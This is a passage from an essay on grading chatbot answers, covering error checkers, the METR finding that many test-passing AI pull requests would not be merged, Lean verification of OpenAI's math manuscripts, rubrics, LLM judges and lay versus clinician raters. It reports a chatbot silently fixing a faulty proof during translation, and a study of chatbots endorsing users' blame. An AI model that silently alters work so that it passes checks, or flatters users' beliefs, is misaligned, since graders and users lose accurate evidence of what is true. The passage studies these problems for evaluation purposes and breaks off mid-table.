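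If the team corrects answers without logging the errors, the reported error rate will be too low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain one error each, and software corrects 60 of them before the graders start. Even perfect graders will find only 40, and the team will report an error rate of 4% for a chatbot that gets 10% of its answers wrong. Comparisons between chatbots will also be unfair, because one that makes 60 mistakes of the kind the software corrects would get the same score as an otherwise identical one that makes none of them. The 4% would be the right figure only if the same software also corrected every answer before users saw it.

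A language model can silently correct an error without being asked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who graded the original proof by whether Lean accepted the translation would have given it full marks.

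### What is left for the crowd

Checkers also change the mix of errors. Suppose a set of answers contains 80 effort-limited errors and 20 knowledge-limited ones, and a checker removes 60 of the effort-limited errors. Half of the remaining 40 errors then need specialists, up from a fifth.

The table shows how many errors people would find, using the detection rates from the first example of a crowd and a panel. The crowd finds 90% of effort-limited errors and no knowledge-limited ones, while the panel finds two thirds of effort-limited errors and 90% of knowledge-limited ones. The last row assumes that the crowd and the panel miss errors independently.

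| Graders | Found among all 100 errors | Found among the 40 left by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 72 (72%) | 18 (45%) |
| Panel | 71 (71%) | 31 (78%) |
| Both | 95 (95%) | 37 (93%) |

Without the checker, the crowd and the panel find about the same number of errors, but with it the panel finds far more than the crowd. The crowd still has to read every answer, so it costs about as much as before but finds a quarter as many errors. If the team already has a panel, adding the crowd finds 24 more errors without the checker and only 6 more with it.

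The crowd may do even worse than this, because the slips that a checker misses aren't a random sample. A program removes wrong sums easily but may leave contradictions in the text, which lay graders in the invented pilot found more slowly than wrong sums. If the crowd finds only 60% of the remaining slips, it catches 12 of the 40 errors.

A team that chose crowd graders based on an old pilot should therefore repeat the pilot on what remains after its checkers run. Knowledge-limited errors haven't become more common, but they now determine which graders are worth paying for.

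### Clean reports and missing clues

A grader who sees "no errors found" at the top of an answer may read it less carefully. In the example above, suppose that clean reports lower the panel's sensitivity to knowledge-limited errors from 90% to 60%, so that it finds 12 of the 20 instead of 18. The total still looks better, because software and specialists together find 85 of the 100 errors, up from 71 without the checker. But the team has caught more arithmetic mistakes while missing six more errors that only specialists could have found.

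The team can measure the effect by removing necessary warnings from answers that still pass every check, then showing the clean report to a random half of the specialists. The report should also list what the software did, for example "recalculated two totals, found three citations, did not check drug interactions". A specialist who reads this list is less likely to assume someone else has already checked the lithium.

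Corrections can also remove useful clues. An invented citation is a reason to doubt the claim it was supposed to support, and several in one answer are a reason to doubt the rest. The publisher of the education editorial asked the authors to explain the references and retracted the editorial when their responses did not resolve the problem. If software had swapped in nine real references, the publisher would have had no reason to ask.

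The log keeps these clues available even if the graders see a corrected copy. The team can use the pilot to check whether answers with slips are also more likely to contain knowledge-limited errors. If they are, the team can give specialists more time for answers with many findings. But it can't skip the answers with no findings, because an error like the missing lithium warning may be an answer's only fault.

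### Code that passes its tests

A clean report can also be accurate but weak evidence that the output is good enough. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tested this for software in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers from three open-source projects, who decide which PRs to merge, reviewed 296 PRs that five AI models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each PR. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

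Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

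The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which is partly a matter of standards. Other changes didn't fix the problem or broke something else, and the tests had missed it. Even when METR counted every change that the maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to acceptance, the models scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so fussiness over finishing touches doesn't fully explain the gap.

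The study assumed that the tests rarely rejected good code. METR checked this assumption on only 27 tasks and found that the tests had rejected good code in one of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 19%. OpenAI had dropped the benchmark two weeks earlier, partly because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of the problems in training. Contamination matters less here because METR compared two ways of grading the same code.

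The newest model in the study came out in 2025, and each model had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the change after a review. The gap may therefore differ for current systems. METR told all the maintainers that the changes had passed tests, so the study can't show whether knowing this made them less careful.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 families of mathematical problems, mostly produced by an unreleased model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine reports a share of about a third.

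A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. The sign error is another example of a slip that a simple correction would not have repaired, because the argument no longer works once the sign is corrected.

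Later assessments are mixed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that lack Lean verification, which make up more than half of the total. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant and that only one of those had a formal proof.

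Even when there is a formal proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Take the claim, unproven for centuries, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. If the formal definition of "prime" accidentally included all odd numbers, the claim would be trivial, because any odd number *n* is 1 + 1 + (*n* − 2). Lean would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

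Such mismatches happen. The researchers who translated 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* made mistakes in 11, though we can't apply that rate to OpenAI's manuscripts, which different people produced with different tools. AI translation has also improved quickly. Quanta Magazine describes Meta's attempt in May 2026 to formalise 26 textbooks as riddled with errors, but reports that independent experts were satisfied with the work of Anthropic and Axiom Math later in the year.

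The formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis and colleagues found this in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI released that proof in September, separately from the 722 manuscripts. One step in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs five. In another step, the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments.

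Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong. According to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So a grader can't rely on the Lean code to verify the paper's argument and has to check that argument separately.

Lean also doesn't check whether anyone can follow the paper. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read a manuscript about one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Benjamin Friedman, another mathematician, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean,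 but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself.

With a formal proof, specialists can at least concentrate on the statement and the definitions it uses. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. Nobody can read all of that, but the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. The hypothesis is short enough for specialists to compare its formal version with the original by hand.

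## Turning specialist knowledge into checks that others can apply

A specialist who grades answers herself has to apply her knowledge to each one. If she writes down what a grader needs to know, other people can apply it for her. A lay grader won't notice the missing lithium warning unaided, but a pharmacist's note telling her to look for one changes the omission from a knowledge-limited error to an effort-limited one, because she can then see in a minute whether the warning is there.

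How much specialist time a written check saves depends on how often the same question comes up. Suppose a pharmacist needs 15 minutes to grade an answer and an hour to write down what a good answer to one question must contain. If others then grade from her notes, she saves time from the fifth answer onwards. That suits a team comparing twenty chatbots on a fixed list of questions. A team that samples real conversations, where hardly any two patients ask the same thing, would need another hour of her time for nearly every answer. That team would do better with notes on situations that recur, such as any answer that recommends a painkiller to someone on lithium.

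### Reference answers and source packs

The simplest note is a reference answer, which is the specialist's own answer to the question. The lay grader compares it with the chatbot's answer, which can help her notice omissions. But two good answers can differ. If the pharmacist recommends another painkiller and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen with all the proper warnings, the lay grader can't tell whether the difference is an error. A wrong reference answer, like some in *Humanity's Last Exam*, will also mislead everyone who uses it.

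A source pack is a short collection of passages the specialist has chosen, for example the NHS page on lithium and other medicines with the line about ibuprofen highlighted. With a pack, graders don't need to rely on the kind of unreliable search results that misled people in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues. They still have to connect the passage with the answer, and the pack won't settle error (e), since the NHS's advice on side effects supports either verdict.

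### Three questions about the lithium answer

A rubric is a written list of criteria against which graders mark an output. For lay graders, the most useful criteria are questions with a yes-or-no answer. A pharmacist might write three for the patient on lithium:

1. Does the answer say that ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood?
2. Does it tell her to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking the two together?
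3. Does it tell her to get medical help the same day for the new tremor and diarrhoea?

The table shows how a lay grader would mark three versions of the answer.

| Version of the answer | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | No |
| Adds the warning about ibuprofen but still calls the symptoms harmless | Yes | Yes | No |
| Corrects both errors but gives the dose as 4,000 mg | Yes | Yes | Yes |

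The first two items catch error (d), the missing warning. The third catches error (e), the false reassurance, but only because the pharmacist thought about the symptoms when she wrote the rubric. The patient had asked about her back, and an author who concentrated on that question might have used the third item for something else. The second version would then have got full marks. The last version gets full marks even with all three items, because none of them mentions the dose.

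The third item also settles in advance how urgent the symptoms are. If the pharmacist is wrong and the patient should go to hospital at once, every lay grader will apply the wrong standard, and their agreement will make the grades look reliable.

Wording matters too, because a lay grader couldn't use a check like "Does the answer warn adequately about interactions?" without knowing what an adequate warning contains. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that even physicians disagree somewhat more about criteria that call for an opinion, but the effect was small. The wording and length of the criteria and the length of the answers together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

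Specialists tend to write criteria that lay graders can use. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians, mathematics teachers, lay users and a language model to write criteria for the same tasks. For a question about breakfast cereal and blood sugar, one dietitian asked for cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and protein. A lay user asked for high-fibre foods. The model's criterion was that the explanation should address the user's goal of managing blood sugar, which mostly repeats the question. Only the dietitian's criterion lets someone with no knowledge of nutrition grade the answer. The participants wrote criteria before they saw any answers and revised them afterwards. A team should do the same, since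 a few real answers may reveal errors that the specialist didn't anticipate.

### How far physicians agree when they have a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests medical chatbots with rubrics. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 mostly synthetic conversations. Most criteria apply to a single conversation. Each one adds points for desirable content or subtracts them for errors, and a language model checks whether an answer meets it. HealthBench also has 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians validated, for critical behaviour such as sending people to emergency care.

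Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made with the consensus criteria. Usually two physicians judged whether the same answer met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and two people who answered at random at that rate would disagree 35% of the time. So the physicians disagreed only about 36% less often than chance would predict.

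Differences in physicians' general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the harshest graders would hardly reduce disagreement. Incomplete or ambiguous conversations had about 2.5 times the odds of a disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Describing the patient fully may therefore improve agreement more than choosing different physicians, though incomplete or ambiguous conversations still explained only about 3% of the variation.

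The model grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. HealthBench reports that the model agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as for physicians with one another. The model was therefore about as good as another physician at predicting a physician's verdict, but these figures don't measure whether the verdict was right.

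Only physicians graded these answers by hand, so HealthBench doesn't show whether lay people could apply its criteria equally well. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence from language models. Three models of different ability graded 490 pairs of medical answers, each pair containing one correct and one false answer. The results depended heavily on which model did the grading when the criteria were general, but the weaker models came closer to the strongest when the criteria named specific facts. Removing the criteria about specific facts raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39% on the hardest pairs. If people behave similarly, graders with the least medical knowledge should benefit most from a specific rubric.

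### Errors that nobody wrote a criterion for

Farrow and colleagues also tested whether existing rubrics would detect errors that the rubric writers hadn't been told about. They used a language model to plant one error at a time in answers to HealthBench questions, without reference to the rubric criteria. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

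The most common result was a tie between the sound and faulty versions, and sometimes the faulty version scored higher. Overall, the sound version scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the faulty one did. On HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics average about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the scores barely distinguished the two versions.

Rubric authors can foresee some kinds of error more easily than others. Their rubrics often covered advice to wait when a patient needed help, as in error (e). Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the clinicians readily agreed that these mattered. An author can't list every wrong number a chatbot might produce, but a program can compare any dose with a table of maximum doses, so mechanical checkers can catch some of what rubrics miss.

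Adding a criterion for each general type of error only partly solves the problem. A grading model using these criteria caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but it often flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly those published after its training data ended. Search-based fact-checking was tried on planted errors from pairs where the rubric scores had tied. It caught about 78% of these errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers.

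Some knowledge is hard to write down before seeing the mistake. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot's answer about how engineers tested an array of microphones. A model developer marked the answer as lacking detail, but a scientist who had worked on the research saw that it left out the main test, which had produced most of the lessons for improving the array. He could now turn that into a yes-or-no item, but he might not have thought to write it beforehand. New research is harder still, because nobody can write a reference answer for a theorem that nobody has proved. A rubric for OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts could require clear definitions and complete proofs, but its writer couldn't have listed the sign error that invalidated three of the manuscripts.

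A full score on a rubric therefore means only that the answer avoided the errors the rubric's author foresaw. Graders should have space to report anything else that looks wrong, and specialists should read some of the answers without the rubric. Otherwise gaps in the rubric may affect the chatbot too, because developers also use rubric scores in training, and errors that lose no points go uncorrected.

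### Faulty, foreign and outdated criteria

Rubrics can also penalise good answers. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. One concerned a patient with acute chest pain, and its rubric came from Brazil. When they only translated the rubric into Japanese, all 54 answers failed the criterion about calling an ambulance because it required Brazilian emergency numbers. After they replaced those with 119, the Japanese number, 48 of the same answers passed.

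Average scores concealed this problem. The ranking of 18 models stayed much the same after the adaptation, even though verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria with new wording. (The model grader also changed its mind on 7.3% of criteria that were identical both times, so not all of those changes came from the wording.)

More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from HealthBench itself. One criterion deducted eight points for desirable first-aid advice. Another rubric awarded seven points for stopping a medicine and also deducted ten for stopping it, apparently because several physicians had written criteria for the case without reconciling them.

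A sound criterion can become wrong when medical advice changes, as Japan's blood-pressure guidelines did in 2025. The pharmacist should therefore record a source and date for each criterion, and someone should recheck the criteria whenever the NHS or the MHRA revises its advice.

### Showing graders an AI critique

A team can have a language model criticise each answer before a person grades it, instead of relying on a rubric. The critique lists suspected errors with reasons and sources, and the grader accepts or rejects each one. If the critique includes the missing lithium warning and links to the NHS page, a lay grader can confirm the error in a minute, even if nobody foresaw it.

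But the grader also has to be able to reject a bad critique. In the invented pilot, lay graders could spot bad critiques about drug warnings but not about the urgency of symptoms, so they would probably approve most critiques about symptoms, right or wrong. Critiques therefore help lay graders mainly with demonstrable errors.

Specialists might defer to a model too, but those in a study by Hisada and colleagues don't seem to have accepted bad drafts. GPT-5.5 used web searches to draft the Japanese criteria from HealthBench's originals. Specialists kept 81% of the drafts and rewrote only about 4% of the criteria from scratch. Two other physicians then reviewed every criterion without knowing who or what had written it. They objected to 5% of the accepted drafts, compared with 14% of the criteria where the specialist had preferred the plain translation.

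The few foreign assumptions that remained were deceptive. In one case, the draft named a Japanese institution but described a service that doesn't exist in Japan. The model mostly added detail, while physicians had to delete and split items and change the points.

A fixed list of common errors can serve as a prompt that takes less work to provide. Martin-Boyle and colleagues compiled 20 error patterns from 68 answers and gave the list to ten other scientists, who were checking a chatbot's answers about their own papers. The scientists noticed incorrect and incomplete statements without the list, and it appeared to help them spot subtle fabrications and citation errors they had overlooked. A second look without the list might also have revealed some of these. Graders should record their own findings before they see any prompt, so that the team can tell what the prompt added.

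### Language models compared with specialists

Unlike most human graders, an LLM judge has some knowledge of pharmacology, law and engineering and doesn't get tired. It should catch many effort-limited and knowledge-limited errors, but its record against specialists is mixed.

In an early comparison, reported in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of chatbot answers to 25 questions in their field, and GPT-4 did the same. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, where chance agreement would be 50%. Telling it to act as an expert raised both figures by four points, which may be a difference of one question in each field. GPT-4 tended to favour detailed answers and overlooked harmful advice that the specialists caught.

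In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on labelling tasks in finance, law and biomedicine. On average, four models agreed with specialists' labels 64% to 69% of the time, and two models that reason at length before answering did little better. Results varied widely by task, with the four models getting 84% to 87% right on one legal task but only 43% to 47% on another. A team therefore can't assume that a model that grades contracts well will also grade court decisions well.

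Results from 2026 are more favourable. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students and three models classify the opinions and feelings expressed in TED talks. They measured agreement with a senior linguist on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the three main categories, the models scored between 0.23 and 0.47 and the students between 0.16 and 0.25. The models did better than the students, none of whom was a native English speaker, but were far from matching the senior linguist. The study used only one senior linguist, so we don't know how closely a second would have agreed with the first.

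The strongest evidence for LLM judges comes from medicine. Hisada and colleagues compared nine model graders with verdicts that physicians had settled after reviewing their disagreements. The models scored between 0.80 and 0.85 out of 1, while individual physicians scored 0.76 against one another. These scores can't be compared directly, because a settled verdict is easier to match than one physician's first opinion. If two physicians agree 76% of the time and make mistakes independently, and the settled verdict is always right, each physician matches it about 86% of the time. Under these assumptions, the best models were roughly as good as one physician.

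The rubric may partly explain why these models did well. They applied criteria that physicians had already written and checked, whereas GPT-4 in 2024 had to come up with its own criteria for good dietary advice. A fairly small model with its reasoning switched off got the top score in the Japanese study by a tiny margin, as one would expect if a grader with a good rubric needs little knowledge of its own.

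LLM judges also work well alongside rule-based checkers. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test with faults planted in the work of medical AI agents. A majority vote of LLM judges caught 87% of the faults and a rule-based checker caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, about what one would expect if their misses were independent. The benchmark's original grader caught 91%, but it passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

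### Whether judges make lay crowds unnecessary

A model that knows the subject and doesn't get tired seems to make a crowd largely redundant for judging general preferences between technical answers. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, lay people made the same choices as GPT-4 80% of the time, so their verdicts added little to the model's. But this comparison didn't count errors, and Tseng and colleagues deliberately left crowd workers out of their own comparison.

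A crowd helps find errors only if it catches some that the judge misses. Suppose a judge finds 80 of 100 errors and a crowd finds 45. The crowd adds nine if the two miss errors independently, but none if the judge has already found all 45. A team can count the overlap on its own reference set. Once software has removed the wrong sums and invented citations, I expect the crowd to add little.

Someone would still have to check the judge's flags, and lay graders can do this for demonstrable errors at lower cost than specialists. A team that wants to know whether patients understand an answer also has to ask people similar to those patients, because a model can only predict what they would say.

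### Errors that the judge and the chatbot share

Planted errors can make an LLM judge look better than it is. If a specialist creates an error by deleting a warning about an interaction from a sound answer, the judge may well have the knowledge to catch the omission. But when a chatbot omits such a warning by itself, it may lack knowledge of the interaction, and a judge trained on much the same text may lack it too.

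Suppose a chatbot and a judge can both identify the same 90% of drug interactions. If a specialist deletes warnings at random, the judge will catch 90% of the deletions. But if the chatbot omits only the warnings for interactions it can't identify, the judge will catch none of the omissions. Real models don't have identical gaps, and chatbots also omit interactions they can identify, so the judge's catch rate will usually fall between these two figures. Still, a team shouldn't assume that a judge that catches 87% of planted faults will catch 87% of real ones.

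To find out, the team can run the judge on errors that specialists have found in the chatbot's real answers, and compare its sensitivity with the figure for planted errors. The specialists must find those errors without the judge's help, or the test will leave out the ones the judge missed. The team should also try a judge from another developer, whose knowledge may differ.

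## Dividing rating dimensions between lay raters and clinicians

Some teams have clinicians score certain dimensions of an answer, such as accuracy, and lay people score others, such as clarity. They do this because a pharmacist can tell whether an answer about lithium is true, but the patient knows best whether she understood it. It is hard to decide who should score each dimension, because a question that sounds like a matter of taste ("Is the answer complete?") can depend on medical knowledge.

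### From Med-PaLM to Google's 2026 framework

Google had both clinicians and lay people rate the answers of Med-PaLM, a medical language model it described in 2023. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) adapted the rating questions to test language models on health questions from African countries. In that study, 321 non-clinicians scored answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, helpfulness and fit with the local context. Fifty-eight clinicians scored correctness, omissions, invented or irrelevant content, and possible harm. The raters didn't know whether a model or a person had written an answer.

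Non-clinicians were instructed not to judge correctness, but for helpfulness they rated whether the answer was "helpful and informative". A rater can hardly agree with that unless she assumes the answer is true, so her score still depends on whether she thinks it is correct.

In an evaluation of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, actors played the patients, and both they and specialist physicians rated the consultations. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT in explaining complex medical reports to patients* (Sun, Reiter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the results were positive on 28 of 32 dimensions rated by the physicians and 24 of 26 rated by the actors.

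In November 2026, Google proposed a general framework for evaluating AI in health that sorts 17 dimensions into three domains: accuracy, safety and usefulness (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, 2026). Clinicians and other experts rate all three domains, so patients don't rate usefulness, even on whether the language is easy to follow and the tone suits the user. Members of the public help in other ways, for example by contributing to specialised test sets. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that an answer's true value depends on a person's experience, preferences and values, and that evaluators can hardly capture this in full.

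### Whether lay people notice inaccurate answers

The main reason not to have lay raters judge accuracy is that they seem to give inaccurate answers good scores. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a language model that is now long out of date, answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The researchers then selected 30 of its high-accuracy answers, 30 of its low-accuracy answers and 30 answers by doctors.

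The study's 300 lay participants took part in three separate experiments. In the most relevant one, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The table gives the share of answers they called valid and the average scores they gave, out of 5.

| Answer | Valid | Trustworthy | Complete and satisfactory | Understandable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.58 |
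| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.97 |

The participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness, with no significant difference. They may have been responding to how the answers were written. The doctors' answers were hasty forum replies, at least one full of typing errors, and participants found them significantly harder to understand.

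The low-accuracy answers may also have been better than the label suggests. Each physician could rate an answer accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate, and an answer that one physician rated accurate and three rated possibly accurate counted as low accuracy. The physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers. Three of them later scored the doctors' answers too, and rated the AI's significantly lower. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the two. Knowing the source may not explain the whole contrast, because the two groups were different people, but a team should still hide the source from its clinicians.

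A newer study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), compares how the two groups rate current styles of answer. Three chatbots each answered 30 medical questions from Reddit. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers, again without knowing the source. The table shows some of their average scores out of 5.

| Chatbot | Accurate (physicians) | Complete (physicians) | Gives clear steps (lay) | Easy to understand (lay) | Trustworthy (lay) |
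|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 4.36 | 3.83 | 3.98 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.87 | 4.03 | 3.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.83 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the physicians separated the chatbots clearly and the lay people rated them all as comparably good, but the second finding holds for only one of the three lay dimensions, trust, where scores differ by 0.15 points. For clear steps, the lay gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is 0.71 points, larger than the physicians' gap of 0.54 for accuracy. For ease of understanding, the lay people ranked the chatbots in the reverse of the physicians' order for accuracy.

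So the lay people could tell the chatbots apart, at least on the dimensions they were suited to judge. Whether they would have missed the differences in accuracy is unknown, because nobody asked them about accuracy. A team that wants to know should have both groups answer the same question about some of the same answers. (The physicians' low scores for Claude's completeness may also have a dull cause, since the researchers capped the length of its answers.)

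Trust is an odd dimension to assign to either lay raters or clinicians, because the survey defined it as whether an answer sounds "reliable and believable", and a false answer can easily sound that way. The correlation between lay raters' trust scores and physicians' accuracy scores was 0.03 for ChatGPT's answers, 0.12 for Claude's and 0.47 for Gemini's. If lay raters trust accurate and inaccurate answers alike, a high trust score indicates how many people a mistake would mislead.

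### Detecting agreement with the user's beliefs

Emotional support looks like a natural subject for lay raters, since the user is the one who needs supporting. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested this with answers that GPT-5.6 wrote to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. They looked for three kinds of behaviour:

- Soothing comforts the user, for instance by saying that her feelings are understandable.
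- Reframing offers another way to see the situation or gently challenges the user's view.
- Endorsing agrees with the user's account of why something happened or who is to blame, or heightens the emotion.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that her sister forgot her birthday out of spite. "That must have hurt" soothes her, "Could she have been overwhelmed at work?" reframes the event, and "She clearly did it on purpose" endorses her interpretation. The last reply may feel the most supportive, but the chatbot has no evidence that it is true.

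Two annotators from a university counselling programme each marked 60 answers for these behaviours. The researchers also recruited 94 American adults, about three for each answer, and used the majority verdict. The table's sensitivity and specificity figures cover only the instances on which both trained annotators agreed. Agreement runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| Behaviour | Lay sensitivity | Lay specificity | Agreement between the two trained annotators | Agreement of two LLM judges with the annotators' average |
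|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 | 0.67 and 0.72 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 | 0.71 and 0.65 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

The 60% figure for endorsing is 18 of 30 instances, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 75%. The researchers counted three types of endorsement separately, so one answer could contribute up to three instances.

Chi and colleagues describe endorsing as a blind spot of lay evaluation, but their lay raters seem to have detected it about as well as soothing and reframing and to have been more reluctant to mark it. In their data, sensitivity plus specificity minus 100%, which is zero for guessing and 100% for perfect detection, was 45% for soothing, 47% for reframing and 46% for endorsing. The raters marked soothing freely, with many false alarms, and marked endorsing only when it was fairly obvious.

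A team could act on a single flag instead of waiting for a majority. If three raters made their errors independently, this rule would find about 92% of the endorsing instances instead of 60%. It would also flag about 55% of the cases with no endorsement, up from 14%, so a trained rater would have a lot to check.

The trained annotators also had trouble with endorsing. Their agreement was only 0.40, and the lay sensitivity figure excludes every instance on which they disagreed. The LLM judges came closer to the annotators' average than the annotators did to each other, but Chi and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the judges better, because an average is easier to match. The results support using LLM judges to monitor large numbers of answers, with trained people checking a sample.

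The study's other main finding is that lay people rated GPT-5.6 about equally helpful when the researchers told it to act as a close friend and when they told it to act as a therapist (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friend endorsed more and reframed less. These similar averages don't prove that lay people failed to notice the difference. The friend agreed with the user's explanation of events in only 13 percentage points more of its answers. Even if raters had taken a full point off each of those extra answers, the friend's average would have fallen by only 0.13, far less than the half-point difference that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

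The study also didn't measure whether endorsing harmed anyone. Sometimes the user is right and deserves to hear it.

### Where clinicians are poor judges

These studies mostly test whether lay people can judge an answer's content. Clinicians are badly placed to judge the separate questions of whether a patient can understand the answer, feels respected by it and knows what to do next.

Suppose the chatbot tells the patient on lithium to "watch your salt". A pharmacist knows that a shortage of sodium raises lithium levels, so she reads this as advice to keep salt intake steady and finds it clear. The patient, who has heard for years that salt is bad for her, cuts down, and her lithium level rises. The knowledge that helps the pharmacist notice the missing ibuprofen warning also makes this ambiguity hard for her to notice, because she already knows what the sentence is supposed to mean.

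A readability formula wouldn't catch it either. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"Watch your salt" has three words of one syllable each, so its grade is about −2.6, which implies that a child who hasn't started school could understand it. The formula is useful for finding long words and sentences, but it doesn't measure whether readers draw the right conclusion from short ones.

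Clinicians' writing also suggests that they aren't always good at communicating with patients. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, found that physicians' answers had average reading grade levels of about 11.5 to 12.5, close to the end of high school. Some chatbots' answers were much harder to read, with grade levels of up to 17.6. Patients consistently preferred AI-rewritten versions of the answers, finding them clearer and better in tone. The study used simulated expert assessments, so it can't show whether real clinicians would have disagreed with the patients. Non-clinicians in *AfriMed-QA* also preferred the models' answers to those of clinicians, which were brief.

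Sun and colleagues compared lay people and clinicians more directly, and their results only partly support the case for lay raters. They had GPT-4 explain invented cancer reports and asked eight lay people and five clinicians to mark problems in its answers. The table shows the average number of problems per answer.

| Type of problem | Lay people | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
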